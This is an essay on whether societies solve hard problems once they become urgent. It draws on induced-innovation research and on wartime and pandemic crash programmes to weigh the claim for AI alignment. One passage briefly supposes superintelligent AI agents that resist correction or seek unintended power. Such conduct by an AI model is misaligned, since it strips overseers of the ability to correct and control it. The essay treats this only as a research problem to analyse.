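# Whether societies solve hard problems when they become urgent, and what this implies for novel technical risks

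## The claim that urgency produces solutions, and what it requires

The urgency thesis is the claim that societies reliably solve hard problems once those problems become pressing. People seldom state it outright, but usually assume it in arguments about famine, fuel, nuclear weapons, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). They expect that a danger looks bad today because few people are working on it, and that more will do so once it is close enough to frighten them. Anyone who expects this has a reason to delay preparation.

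In its strongest form, the thesis relies on self-interest and spare resources rather than foresight or goodwill. A large modern society has far more money, skill and organisation than it spends on any one danger. When a danger comes close, politicians fear losing their seats, firms see a market, and researchers find it easier to get funding. Many groups start on the problem at once, and perhaps only one has to succeed. Forecasters who assume that effort will stay at today's level leave out this response, an error that Stefan Schubert named in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*.

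Joseph Tainter, who wrote *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, made a similar scholarly argument. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, the geographer Jared Diamond (2003) quotes Tainter's doubt that ancient states could have fallen because they mismanaged their environment. Tainter reasoned that these states had administrators and could move labour and resources, so coping with a failing resource base ought to be "one of the things that complex societies do best". Diamond replied that several of them had failed in this way, though archaeologists still dispute some of his cases, especially Easter Island.

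### Adams's law and Pichai's remark

Scott Adams, the cartoonist who created *Dilbert*, called this thesis the Law of Slow-Moving Disasters. In an interview for *Review of Scott Adams' "How to Fail at Almost Everything"*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, he said that "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed." He was discussing the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence. Adams thought the Singularity was very probable and expected it to turn out all right because of the law.

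Adams has also argued for the law using the examples of food, nuclear war, oil and the American national debt, of which food is the best. Thomas Malthus, the English economist, warned around 1800 that population tends to outgrow its food supply, and farmers then improved their methods. Demographers now expect world population to peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, and farmers can already grow enough for that many, according to *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on the history blog ACOUP. But better farming is only part of the explanation. Population growth is also ending, and few of the parents who had smaller families did so in response to Malthus's warning.

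Oil fits the law too, since drillers kept finding new ways to extract it, although they were mostly building on an industry that already knew how. The other two examples are weaker. The global nuclear war that people around Adams expected when he was growing up has not come, but there were several close calls, the Cold War ended with a Soviet collapse that surprised nearly everyone, and the weapons still exist. On the debt, Adams pointed to a shrinking deficit. A deficit is the amount a government borrows in a year, so the debt kept growing while the deficit shrank, and the deficit has since widened again.

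Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, applied the same idea to AI in June 2025. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman puts his own "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys human civilisation, at about 10% and asks for Pichai's. Pichai gives no number. He observes that a large organisation can achieve almost anything once its incentives line up, and concedes that organising all of humanity that way is very tough. A high enough risk, he then suggests, would do the organising: should p(doom) prove to be large, then sooner or later "all of humanity is aligned in making sure that's not the case". He calls this a "self-modulating aspect" of the danger. He also says "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", and that he has faith in humanity rising to meet it. (The highlight clip at the head of the transcript has a garbled version of that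 sentence, in which Pichai can seem to deny that the risk is high.)

Pichai argues that a high risk leads people to work together, and that working together leads to a solution. His reason for the first step is that everyone's survival is at stake. For the second, he offers only confidence that people can solve any problem they collectively put their minds to. The first step is also weak because people respond to the risk they perceive, so a high risk won't unite them if most of them think it is low. People who trust that urgency will produce a solution may also feel less of the alarm that is supposed to produce it. One commenter on the Adams interview wanted the law challenged early, before it made people complacent.

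### Always, usually, or more often than otherwise

Adams and Pichai are not quite making the same claim, and much of the disagreement about urgency comes from running three claims together.

The boldest version of the claim is that urgency always produces a solution. Adams's wording commits him to this, at least for dangers with long notice, and one clear failure is enough to refute it. Commenters on *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything”* proposed tobacco, overfishing and the African slave trade, among others, as counterexamples. A defender can decide after each failure that the notice was too short or that the problem did get fixed eventually, but then the claim no longer predicts anything.

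A more moderate claim is that urgency usually produces a solution. Testing this would require a list of urgent problems chosen without regard to how they ended. Adams's four examples do not meet that standard, because all of them are disasters that had not happened. Even a high success rate in the past would be evidence about the next problem only to the extent that it resembles the earlier ones.

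The weakest claim is that urgency raises the chance of a solution. Hardly anyone disputes it, but it gives little comfort by itself. Pressure could quadruple the chance of success from 5% to 20%, and failure would still be the likely outcome. Pichai moves from this claim to the strongest one within a few sentences, saying first that alarm would lead to more progress and then that humanity can solve whatever it sets its mind to.

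### Hard, urgent, novel, solved

A problem is hard if people who want it solved, and can pay, have no existing method that would solve it. This definition excludes routine emergencies. A city that urgently repairs a burst water main is using a known method, so the repair is not evidence that urgency produces solutions to hard problems.

Urgency involves both a deadline and the pressure people feel to act, and either can be present without the other. The lead time is the time between recognising a danger and the point after which nobody can avert it, and a problem grows more urgent as the lead time runs out. Adams's law concerns slow disasters because they leave time to act. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, drew the opposite lesson in a report on slow threats. It said that even when such problems get attention, they seldom move people to action, because human brains did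 not evolve to respond to large, slow-moving dangers. If both are right, people have time to deal with a slow danger but don't feel pressure to, while a sudden danger creates that pressure too late for them to act. The claim that urgency produces solutions therefore requires a period in which people feel pressure and still have time to act.

A problem is novel if, when it becomes urgent, neither it nor a closely similar problem has already been solved. Similar problems matter because people in an unfamiliar situation reason from familiar ones. Diamond gives the example of the Norse settlers of Iceland, who cleared forest for pasture as they had in Norway. The land seemed to pose a problem they had long practice in solving, but its soil was light volcanic ash, which erodes more easily than Norway's heavy clay. Within a few generations, half of Iceland's soil had ended up in the sea.

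AI alignment is the attempt to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* addresses its hardest form, which concerns agents that are vastly better than any human expert at almost every mental task and might resist correction or seek power that nobody meant them to have. Some call this problem novel because no one has ever had to control such a system, and because people may be unable to test in advance for the ways it could fail, as a commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected. Pichai told Fridman that humanity had never dealt with a technology that progressed so fast and had no clear ceiling. That is in tension with his confidence, which rests on humanity's general record with other problems.

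"Solved" is the hardest of the four words to define. The commenters who argued over Adams's law disagreed about whether tobacco was a failure. One pointed out that people had known for about six decades that smoking kills, yet deaths worldwide kept rising. Another answered that regulation and education had reduced the toll in the United States within a few decades, and that poorer countries would probably follow. Both could be right about the facts, because they were considering different populations and different deadlines. The first commenter proposed a reasonable minimum standard, that a problem should not be called solved while it is still getting worse.

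Beyond that minimum there are degrees. A full solution removes the danger and keeps whatever people wanted from the thing that caused it. A partial solution leaves some of the harm in place, or keeps people safe only under restrictions. People avoid a problem when they give up, or never start, the activity that would create it. Carlsmith draws the lines for alignment in a similar way:

- Developers *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents.
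- They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep control, but can safely use them only for limited tasks or under tight confinement.
- They *solve* it if they keep control and can also safely draw on the agents' main abilities.

Carlsmith calls safety without the main benefits of superintelligence a "costly non-failure", and would accept it if necessary. The distinction also affects how to judge historical cases. Governments have so far kept nuclear weapons from destroying the world, which counts as handling the problem in Carlsmith's sense but isn't evidence that anyone has solved it. Critics of the urgency thesis should not count every unsolved problem as a disaster, since avoiding a problem sometimes means giving up little.

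### Five steps

For urgency to lead to a solution, a sequence of things has to happen.

1. Recognition: people in a position to act see the danger and understand it well enough to work on the right thing. For nearly a century the US Forest Service aimed to put out every reported fire by ten o'clock the next morning. Everyone could see the fires. What the Service missed, in Diamond's account, was that small fires burn off dead wood, which otherwise piles up and feeds enormous ones.
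2. Redirected effort: money and capable people move to the problem. Diamond thinks that failing even to try is perhaps the commonest failure of all. Those who profit from leaving things alone are often few and highly motivated, while the losers are many and each loses little.
3. Discovery: somebody finds a method that would work.
4. Testing: people establish that it works before their safety depends on it.
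5. Adoption: everyone whose conduct matters uses the method, and does so in time. After 1971 Montana required mining companies to clean up abandoned mines, and some took out the ore and then declared bankruptcy, which left the public with billions of dollars in costs.

The sequence resembles one that Diamond proposed for the failures of whole societies: they do not anticipate a problem, do not perceive it when it arrives, do not try to solve it, or try and do not succeed. His last stage includes discovery, testing and adoption. Grouping them does no harm for many of his cases, because the remedy was easy to describe (cut down fewer trees) and hard to agree on. With a new technical danger, one of these steps can succeed while another fails. Researchers can have a promising method and no safe way to test it, or one developer can have a method that works while a rival does not use it. Carlsmith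 explicitly allows for the second case, in which one developer solves alignment, in his sense, when it is already too late to stop a disaster that another has set off.

A little arithmetic shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose each of the five has an 80% chance of going well, and that the chances are independent. The chance that all five go well is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. To reach 90% overall, each step would need a chance of nearly 98%. Someone can be fairly optimistic about every part of the process and still have no right to be optimistic about the whole.

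Calculations of this kind have a poor reputation, and partly deserve it. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which comes to under 2%. *The multiple stage fallacy*, a critique by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, notes that once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky mainly argues that each probability has to be conditional on success in the earlier stages. A candidate who has passed four stages has turned out to be stronger than the forecaster supposed, so the estimates for later stages should rise. *Multiple stage fallacy* also points out that a motivated sceptic may be tempted to keep adding stages until any conclusion looks improbable.

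The five steps are not independent. A government that recognises a danger early is probably well run, and so more likely to fund the work and enforce the result. Late recognition makes every later step less likely to succeed, because it leaves less time. Problems also differ in kind. If half of all urgent problems are familiar, with a 95% chance of success at each step, and half are unfamiliar, with a 65% chance, the average for each step is still 80%, but the overall chance of success rises from 33% to about 44%. That overall chance is about 77% for the familiar problems and 12% for the unfamiliar ones. A good general record could therefore be real and still mislead anyone facing an unfamiliar problem.

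The product of the five chances also differs from the chance of escaping disaster, because people sometimes escape in other ways, as when birth rates fell for reasons that had little to do with Malthus, or avoid the dangerous activity altogether.

A step that fails once may succeed on a second try. If people get two independent attempts at each step, an 80% chance of success becomes 96%, and the chance of completing all five steps goes from 33% to about 82%. That difference alone could account for most of the optimism about urgency. But second attempts use up lead time, a research group that has misunderstood a problem may well misunderstand it again, and some failures leave nobody able to try again.

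## How need redirects research

Of the five steps, economists have measured redirected effort most carefully. They call this induced innovation, in which a change in prices, scarcity or need leads inventors to work on different things. It provides some of the firmest support for the urgency thesis, because the evidence comes from measured responses to real shortages rather than from a few remembered successes.

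In 1932, the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, firms gain more from inventions that save on it, so they look for them. If wages rise, for instance, they look for machines that replace workers. Economists later built formal models of this, and in the 1970s Hans Binswanger added that the response also depends on how productive research on the problem is.

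### Acemoglu's model

Hicks's version implies that inventors try to save whatever is scarce. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, gave a more general account in which inventors sometimes develop technology that uses whatever is plentiful. He was partly trying to explain why new technology had favoured skilled workers for decades, even as they became more common.

The model is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose that mills can spin American or Indian cotton, and that each needs its own machines. A firm can pay a fixed cost to design a new machine for one of them, and then holds a patent and sells the machine at a monopoly price. The value of a design, V, is proportional to

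p^(1/α) × Z / r

where p is the price of cloth made from that kind of cotton, Z is the quantity of the cotton, r is the interest rate, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the raw material contributes to output.

Two effects influence V. The *price effect* works through p. When a kind of cotton is scarce, cloth made from it sells for more, so machines for it are worth more. This is the closest the model comes to the proverb that necessity is the mother of invention. The *market-size effect* works through Z. When a kind of cotton is plentiful, more of it has to pass through machines, so a new design has more buyers. A larger supply raises Z but lowers p, so the two effects oppose each other.

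If a design costs the same for either cotton, firms keep entering the more valuable line until the two values are equal:

p(Indian)^(1/α) × Z(Indian) = p(American)^(1/α) × Z(American)

Which effect wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This number measures how readily users switch between the two inputs when their relative price changes. If they switch readily, extra Indian cotton hardly lowers its price, the market-size effect dominates, and inventors work on the plentiful input. If they can barely switch, the price drops sharply and inventors work on the scarce one. In the long run the ratio of Indian to American designs varies with the ratio of supplies raised to the power σ − 1, and the relative price of the raw cotton with the same ratio raised to the power σ − 2. If Indian cotton becomes twice as plentiful relative to American, the results are:

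| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Designs for Indian cotton, relative to American | Price of Indian cotton, relative to American |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 0.35 |
| 1 | unchanged | × 0.5 |
| 1.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 2 | × 2 | unchanged |
| 3 | × 4 | × 2 |

In the bottom row, the input gets more expensive as it becomes more plentiful, because so many new machines are developed for it that demand grows faster than supply.

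Need enters this model only through what buyers will pay. People who badly need something add little to V if they have no money or are too few. Even a danger that threatens everyone would not change V until a government or some other buyer paid to reduce it.

### Cotton in the American Civil War

*Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2015) tested the model on a real shortage. In 1860 the American South supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton and India 17%. War broke out in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports, and by 1862 India's share had risen to 74%. The scale of the conflict surprised people, and the British government, committed to free markets, barely intervened.

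Indian cotton was a poor substitute. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, and the American saw gins used to remove them cut the fibre up. The cotton also arrived tightly compressed and full of dirt, some of which middlemen had added to increase the weight. Mills therefore needed better gins, better openers and scutchers to loosen the fibres and knock out debris, and better carding machines to clean the fibres further.

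In a 2014 draft of the article, Hanlon compared patents for the machines that mattered for Indian cotton with patents for 19 other types of preparing and spinning technology. Before the war, these machines accounted for only 4–6% of the patents. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back at 6% by 1867. His main regression implies that wartime patenting of these machines roughly tripled relative to the others. Patents whose owners later paid to renew them, a sign of quality, also increased, though that result is less certain. Hanlon also estimates that spinners lost 22% of the weight of Indian cotton in 1862, but only 15.5% to 17.9% by 1866–68.

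Relative prices then moved as the model predicts when the elasticity is high. Indian cotton at first became much cheaper relative to American, as expected when its relative supply jumped. Its relative price began to climb in October 1862, and from 1863 until the early 1870s it stayed at or above the pre-war level, even though Indian cotton was still far more plentiful relative to American than before the war. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become relatively plentiful, but the quantities were too small to interest inventors, and their relative prices mostly stayed low. Hanlon concedes that learning by doing might explain part of this, since firms may have improved the machines because they were making more of them.

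This is a good case for the urgency thesis. Inventors responded within the first year, and nobody had to organise them. But they did not spare Lancashire the crisis. Output fell by as much as half, hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or went on short time, and production recovered only when the war ended. The response may also have depended on what people expected. Many in the trade thought the end of slavery would reduce American supply for a long time, perhaps for good, so a machine for Indian cotton looked like a lasting investment. They would have had less reason to invest if they had expected the shortage to pass.

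### Energy prices and patents

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to study how inventors responded to the energy crises. Patent applications rose sharply in some fields. Solar energy applications went from 10 in 1972 to 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975.

The average response was much smaller. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003), a later summary, gives a long-run elasticity of 0.354 for 11 energy technologies, so a 10% rise in energy prices eventually increases their share of patenting by about 3.5%, and a doubling increases it by about 28%. Popp assumed that people forecast prices from past prices, giving each year 0.829 times the weight of the year after it. On that assumption, over half of the full effect comes within five years.

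Patenting in most of the technologies also peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes the early decline to diminishing returns, with further discoveries becoming harder as inventors made the easier ones. Newer energy patents received fewer citations from later patents than older ones did, even after he adjusted for the number of patents that could have cited them, which suggests that the newer ones gave inventors less to build on. In a 1999 draft, he pointed out that a loss of political support would not explain the early decline, because the decline began under President Carter, when support for energy research was at its highest. He also estimated in the draft that yearly changes in the usefulness of earlier inventions affected patenting about twice as much as price changes did, though he later revised the draft's price elasticities.

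If research effort follows expected returns, people may leave a problem because it has turned out to be hard, even though it is as pressing as ever. This complicates the view that societies solve hard problems when they become urgent.

A rise in patenting also does not guarantee that inventors are working on the most important part of the problem. Until 1990, American rules required most new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Inventors patented many ways to make scrubbers cheaper to run, but none of this work made them remove more sulphur, because nobody earned anything by exceeding 90%. The Clean Air Act of 1990 introduced tradable pollution permits, which made extra removal worth money. Patenting fell, but scrubbers became more effective, and in 1995 power companies installed 11 that removed at least 95%.

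Still, the gains from energy research were large. Popp found that the median energy patent saved $14.5 million worth of energy in the long run, while the industries concerned spent about $2.25 million on research per patent. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson modelled the whole economy and estimated that the share of income going to fossil energy would eventually rise to a little under 10%, compared with 100% without innovation directed at saving energy.

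The economist Matt Clancy discusses the same research in his newsletter essay *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*. He writes that energy-saving technology stagnated before the oil shocks and improved steadily after them. Labour-saving technology seems to have improved more slowly over the same period, so some of the effort to save energy may have come at the expense of other work, though he warns that the evidence for this is thin. Much of the benefit came after energy prices had fallen again, and renewable energy took decades to replace a significant share of fossil fuels.

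### Heat and American farmland

A warming climate builds pressure more slowly than a blockade or an oil embargo, so it is closer to the slow disasters Adams had in mind. In *Does Directed Innovation Mitigate Climate Damage?*, later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Moscona and Sastry (2022) studied how American plant breeders had responded to warming and how much their response had helped.

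Moscona and Sastry found that as the climate warmed, breeders turned towards the crops under most stress. Breeders could have done the opposite. If new varieties do best in a good climate, breeders may earn more by improving crops that are already thriving, and innovation then makes the damage from warming worse. The study measured how much each crop's growing areas had warmed beyond the temperature the crop can tolerate, and compared this with the number of new varieties on sale. For the average crop, changing exposure to extreme heat increased the development of new varieties by about 20%. Patents that mentioned heat, drought or climate change also increased, while other patents for the same crops showed no clear change.

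They compared counties to find out whether this protected farmers. A county whose crops also suffered heat elsewhere in the country should have more heat-resistant varieties to choose from, because breeders had a larger market for them. In a county with median exposure to such innovation, each extra degree-day of extreme heat a year (a measure of both the heat's intensity and its duration) lowered the value of farmland by 0.010%. At the 75th percentile of exposure, the loss was 0.003%. From such differences, they calculated that innovation had offset 19.9% of the potential loss in land value from damaging temperature trends since 1960 (95% confidence interval 15.3% to 24.5%). They projected that it would offset 13% of the damage by 2100 under an intermediate greenhouse gas scenario.

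Need produced only a partial solution, since four-fifths of the damage remained even in a rich country with a large seed industry. Moscona and Sastry say that technology looks far from able to absorb all the risks.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Problems with Poor Proxies*, argues that even the 20% is unsupported. The variable for "innovation exposure" is the average heat that a county's crops suffered in other counties, and it contains no data on innovation. Because hot decades tend to be hot in many places at once, this variable is almost identical to the county's own heat. The analysis therefore comes close to testing whether heat does less extra damage in places that are already hot. It does, for a reason unrelated to plant breeding: once land is too hot for a crop, further heat can't take much more off its value.

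Fitzgerald then measured innovation directly, using the numbers of new varieties and patents from the same data. With these measures, the protective effect shrank by at least 99.8% in standardised terms and was no longer statistically significant. Moscona and Sastry answered his questions and commented on his paper.

The criticism of the proxy is persuasive, but it doesn't establish that innovation gave no protection. Counting varieties and patents gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major one, and breeders may release more varieties for crops that are struggling for other reasons, which would hide a benefit. Fitzgerald tried to address the second problem by using heat elsewhere to predict innovation, but that heat was a poor predictor, so the test was weak. The evidence that breeders changed direction is better than the evidence that this made farmers much safer.

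### The price of moving a scientist

Machine makers and seed companies can sell what they invent, but much basic research has no such market, so a funder has to pay researchers to change topic. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimates how much this costs at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research.

Most NIH grants let scientists propose their own topics. But the agency also holds targeted competitions, each with roughly $2–3 million for work on a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. Myers looked at how closely each subject resembled a scientist's earlier work, how much money was on offer and who applied. From this he inferred how much money scientists wanted in return for changing subjects. Similarity to their earlier work affected their decisions to apply much more than the size of the fund, according to the American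 Economic Association, which published the article.

Redirecting research is expensive. Myers (2019) reported in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change the content of their research by 30%, which is more than the NIH sets aside for a typical targeted competition. In an earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers called a shift of one standard deviation qualitatively small and reported that it required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

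Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Those who won funding published more than those who lost, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. Lasting change would presumably cost more, and scientists who move far from their earlier work may also face a pivot penalty.

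In the published article, Myers finds that the scientists who pursue these targeted grants are more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. His estimates describe people with established research programmes. Students who have not yet chosen a field may be cheaper to attract, but training them uses up years of lead time.

### What inventors already knew

In the cotton case, inventors were fastest with the machines they knew best. Patents for carding machines rose first, and many covered changes to parts of existing machines. Dobson & Barlow, a large manufacturer, took 53 orders during the war to alter at least 1,085 carding machines that mills already owned. Gin patents did not peak until 1863–64. British firms had little experience of making gins, and Dobson & Barlow seems to have made none before the war, then went through four designs in about four years. Indian cotton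 still posed a difficult problem rather than a novel one, because the firm could draw on earlier work. One of its four designs was a Macarthy gin, a type first patented in the United States in 1840.

In his 1999 draft, Popp suspected that some of the know-how behind the first wave of energy patents existed before the crisis, and that inventors took it "off the shelf" once high prices made it worth selling. The number of clinical trials rose sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic, but Clancy points out that most of them tested existing drugs on the new disease, and most of those failed. He argues that invention requires knowledge as well as necessity.

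Acemoglu's model assumes that any firm that pays the fixed cost gets a working design, so the firm only has to decide whether the design will earn back the money. With a novel problem, nobody knows what a solution would cost, and possibly no amount of money would produce one in time. A bigger reward will still attract more people to work on the problem, but the model gives no basis for predicting whether any of them will succeed.

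Data on patents and new crop varieties also leave out work that never produced a result someone could register or sell. When Popp assembled his energy patents, he left out technologies that had no clear category in the patent system, so his elasticity of 0.354 is an average for fields in which inventors had something to build on. Patenting in those fields fell as the earlier work became less useful. A problem that nobody knew how to begin solving would hardly appear in such data, however urgent it was and however many people were working on it.

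## Crash programmes that succeeded

A government facing an emergency can start a crash programme, a large, time-pressed research effort aimed at one practical goal, instead of waiting for prices to attract inventors. The best evidence for the urgency thesis comes from three programmes that produced penicillin in bulk, the atomic bomb and the vaccines against COVID-19. In each case, well-informed people had doubted that anyone could do it in the time available.

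### The wartime research office

In June 1940, as France fell to Germany, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to set up a committee, led by Bush, to put civilian scientists to work on military problems. Within a year it had grown into the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with a second branch for medicine. Until then, the federal government had paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. The OSRD signed over 2,200 contracts with firms and universities and spent more than $536 million, or over $9 billion in 2022 prices.

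*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), led by Vannevar Bush, was organised for speed. On the weapons side, its scientists drew up proposals with officers who had seen the problem in the field, a committee voted every week, and Bush made the final decision. Projects had to look feasible and likely to help in the current war. Bush put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought it had a better chance of being ready in time. Contractors usually started work weeks or months before they signed a contract. When nobody could tell which method would succeed, the OSRD often funded several at once, and in some programmes the government built production plants before anyone knew whether the process would work.

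The feasibility requirement matters when people cite the OSRD's record, because an agency that picks problems its experts expect to solve within a few years will succeed more often than one that has to take urgent problems as they come. Even so, the OSRD did not solve every problem it picked. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) conceded that the Allies had countered the V-2, Germany's ballistic missile, only by capturing its launch sites.

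The war also made it easier to move scientists to new topics, which Myers found to be very difficult in peacetime. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD research had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. Many leaders of the radar work had been studying the atomic nucleus. James Conant, one of the OSRD's leaders, later reflected that people outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle.

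### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed in 1928 that a mould had killed the bacteria around it. He named the active substance penicillin but could not purify it, and for a decade hardly anyone made progress. In 1939 Howard Florey's team at Oxford took up the problem. By August 1940 they had purified enough to publish results showing that it protected infected mice. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) reports that their first patient, a policeman treated in February 1941, improved strikingly within a day, but the supply ran out before they could finish the treatment, and he died a few weeks later.

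When Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley flew to the United States for help in June 1941, they already knew that penicillin worked, but they needed far more of it. Researchers at a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that the mould grew much better on corn steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch. A mouldy cantaloupe from a market yielded a strain that made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Drug companies then worked out how to grow the mould in deep tanks instead of shallow dishes, by stirring the liquid and bubbling air through it.

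These were real discoveries made under pressure, but they had a close precedent. According to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*, manufacturers were already growing other moulds in large vats to make acids for food, and Pfizer had been producing citric acid this way since 1919.

Accounts differ on when the supply of penicillin met the need for it. Gaynes says it did so for the Allied forces in September 1943. But Gross and Sampat put American output in December 1943 at 425 million units a month, enough for only about 425 patients at roughly a million units each. By June 1944 output had reached 117.5 billion units a month, enough for over 100,000 patients. This fits the recollection of Chester Keefer, the wartime "penicillin czar", that there was enough for the armed forces by D-Day (quoted in Sampat, 2022, *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*).

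Historians disagree about how well the companies cooperated. *Alexander Fleming*, a biographical article, credits an unprecedented free exchange of technical information. Sampat's evidence suggests they shared less. When Bush asked four leading firms to pool their results in October 1941, three would not commit themselves. Some of them later signed agreements with one another, but in 1943 Bush still complained that the firms had not made their manufacturing methods generally available. Albert Elder, who coordinated the expansion of production, thought freer exchange would have sped it up. Sampat's account is more convincing because it draws on what the people in charge wrote at the time and afterwards. The programme seems to have succeeded with less cooperation than its reputation suggests.

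The leaders of the OSRD's medical committee preferred making penicillin chemically to growing the mould, because they thought it surer. They recruited nine firms, two universities and a government laboratory to find out how, and some of the scientists promised results within months. The effort failed, partly because nobody knew the shape of the molecule, which X-ray studies established only in 1945, according to *What's in a Name?*. Chemists built on the wartime work to achieve a general synthesis in the 1950s.

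Need alone would not have been enough either. According to Gaynes, scientists in occupied France produced only enough penicillin for about 30 patients before the war ended. German scientists had made the drug by October 1944, but Allied air raids prevented mass production. The Americans had intact factories, plenty of corn and a government willing to pay.

### The atomic bomb

Scientists in Germany and Denmark discovered and explained nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split, releasing energy and further neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt in 1939. He set up a committee, but the government spent little for two years. The OSRD's leaders were divided over whether the research had any military use.

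In October 1941 Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that an atomic bomb looked possible. He was relying on laboratory data and could not say whether anyone could separate enough uranium. Roosevelt told him to proceed, and after Pearl Harbor that December the work became an all-out effort. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, which cannot sustain the explosive chain reaction a bomb needs. Scientists therefore had to extract the rare uranium-235 or use a reactor to turn uranium-238 into plutonium, an element that chemists at Berkeley had identified only in early 1941.

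By May 1942 there were five competing methods, three for separating uranium and two for making plutonium. The OSRD's scientists proposed building pilot plants for all five. Fear of a German bomb was so strong that builders started on the huge production plants before they had learned anything from the pilot plants (Gross and Sampat, 2021, *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*). In December 1942 the Chicago team ran the first controlled chain reaction, in a reactor that would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. By mid-1943 the scientists had dropped two of the five methods, and the Army had taken over the research as part of the Manhattan Project.

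Much of the work on the atomic bomb was basic science. In 1940 physicists still had to establish which isotopes would split and how to sustain a chain reaction. Gross and Sampat call the programme unusual for the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which otherwise mostly applied existing knowledge.

The plutonium bomb then unexpectedly needed a new design. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, had intended to fire one piece of plutonium into another down a gun barrel. In the spring of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos tested plutonium from a reactor and found that it contained too much plutonium-240, an isotope whose atoms often split by themselves and release stray neutrons. These neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had come together, and the bomb would fizzle.

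That summer the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun and reorganised around implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it is dense enough to explode. Seth Neddermeyer had been studying the idea at Los Alamos since 1943, but only on a small scale, and no one knew how to make a blast compress a sphere evenly. Specialists eventually did it by combining fast- and slow-burning explosives to bend the blast wave inwards, much as a lens bends light. The first test, Trinity, succeeded on 16 July 1945, about a year after the change of plan.

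Implosion is the best evidence in the three programmes that urgent effort can solve a nearly novel problem. But the team had help that other researchers may lack. They knew roughly from theory how even the squeeze had to be, and they could practise on ordinary metal as often as they liked. They also had a fallback, because the gun design still worked for uranium. They trusted it so much that the Army dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing one.

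The bomb arguably came too late for the emergency that prompted it, since Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test. Germany's own nuclear programme never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, even though German chemists had discovered fission and the country was fighting for its survival.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Late that April, a *New York Times* editorial warned that a vaccine probably wouldn't arrive any time soon, since most candidates fail and the fastest vaccine had taken four years to develop. Decades of research on HIV had produced no vaccine. Yet Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020. The United States authorised it on 11 December and Moderna's vaccine a week later.

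Both vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells that take it up make the coronavirus's spike, the protein it uses to enter cells, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Four pieces of this design were in place before 2020:

- *The target.* Coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks of SARS from 2002 and MERS from 2012. Work on those viruses had pointed to the spike as the part to aim at.
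- *A stable spike.* The spike changes shape as it fuses with a cell, and antibodies work best against the earlier shape. In 2017 Jason McLellan, Barney Graham and colleagues reported that they could lock the MERS spike in that shape by replacing two of its amino acids.
- *Modified mRNA.* Ordinary synthetic mRNA sets off inflammation. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed in 2005 that altering one of its chemical building blocks largely prevents this.
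- *Delivery.* mRNA breaks down quickly unless something protects it. American regulators had approved a drug in 2018 that used tiny fatty particles to carry another kind of RNA into cells.

Moderna and the NIH had been working together on a MERS vaccine. They settled on the design of their COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's sequence and injected the first volunteer on 16 March. Two months later the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, which supported eight vaccine candidates of several types. It paid for clinical trials, factories and doses made before the trials had finished, and it ordered large quantities in advance. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but it had an advance order worth almost $2 billion.

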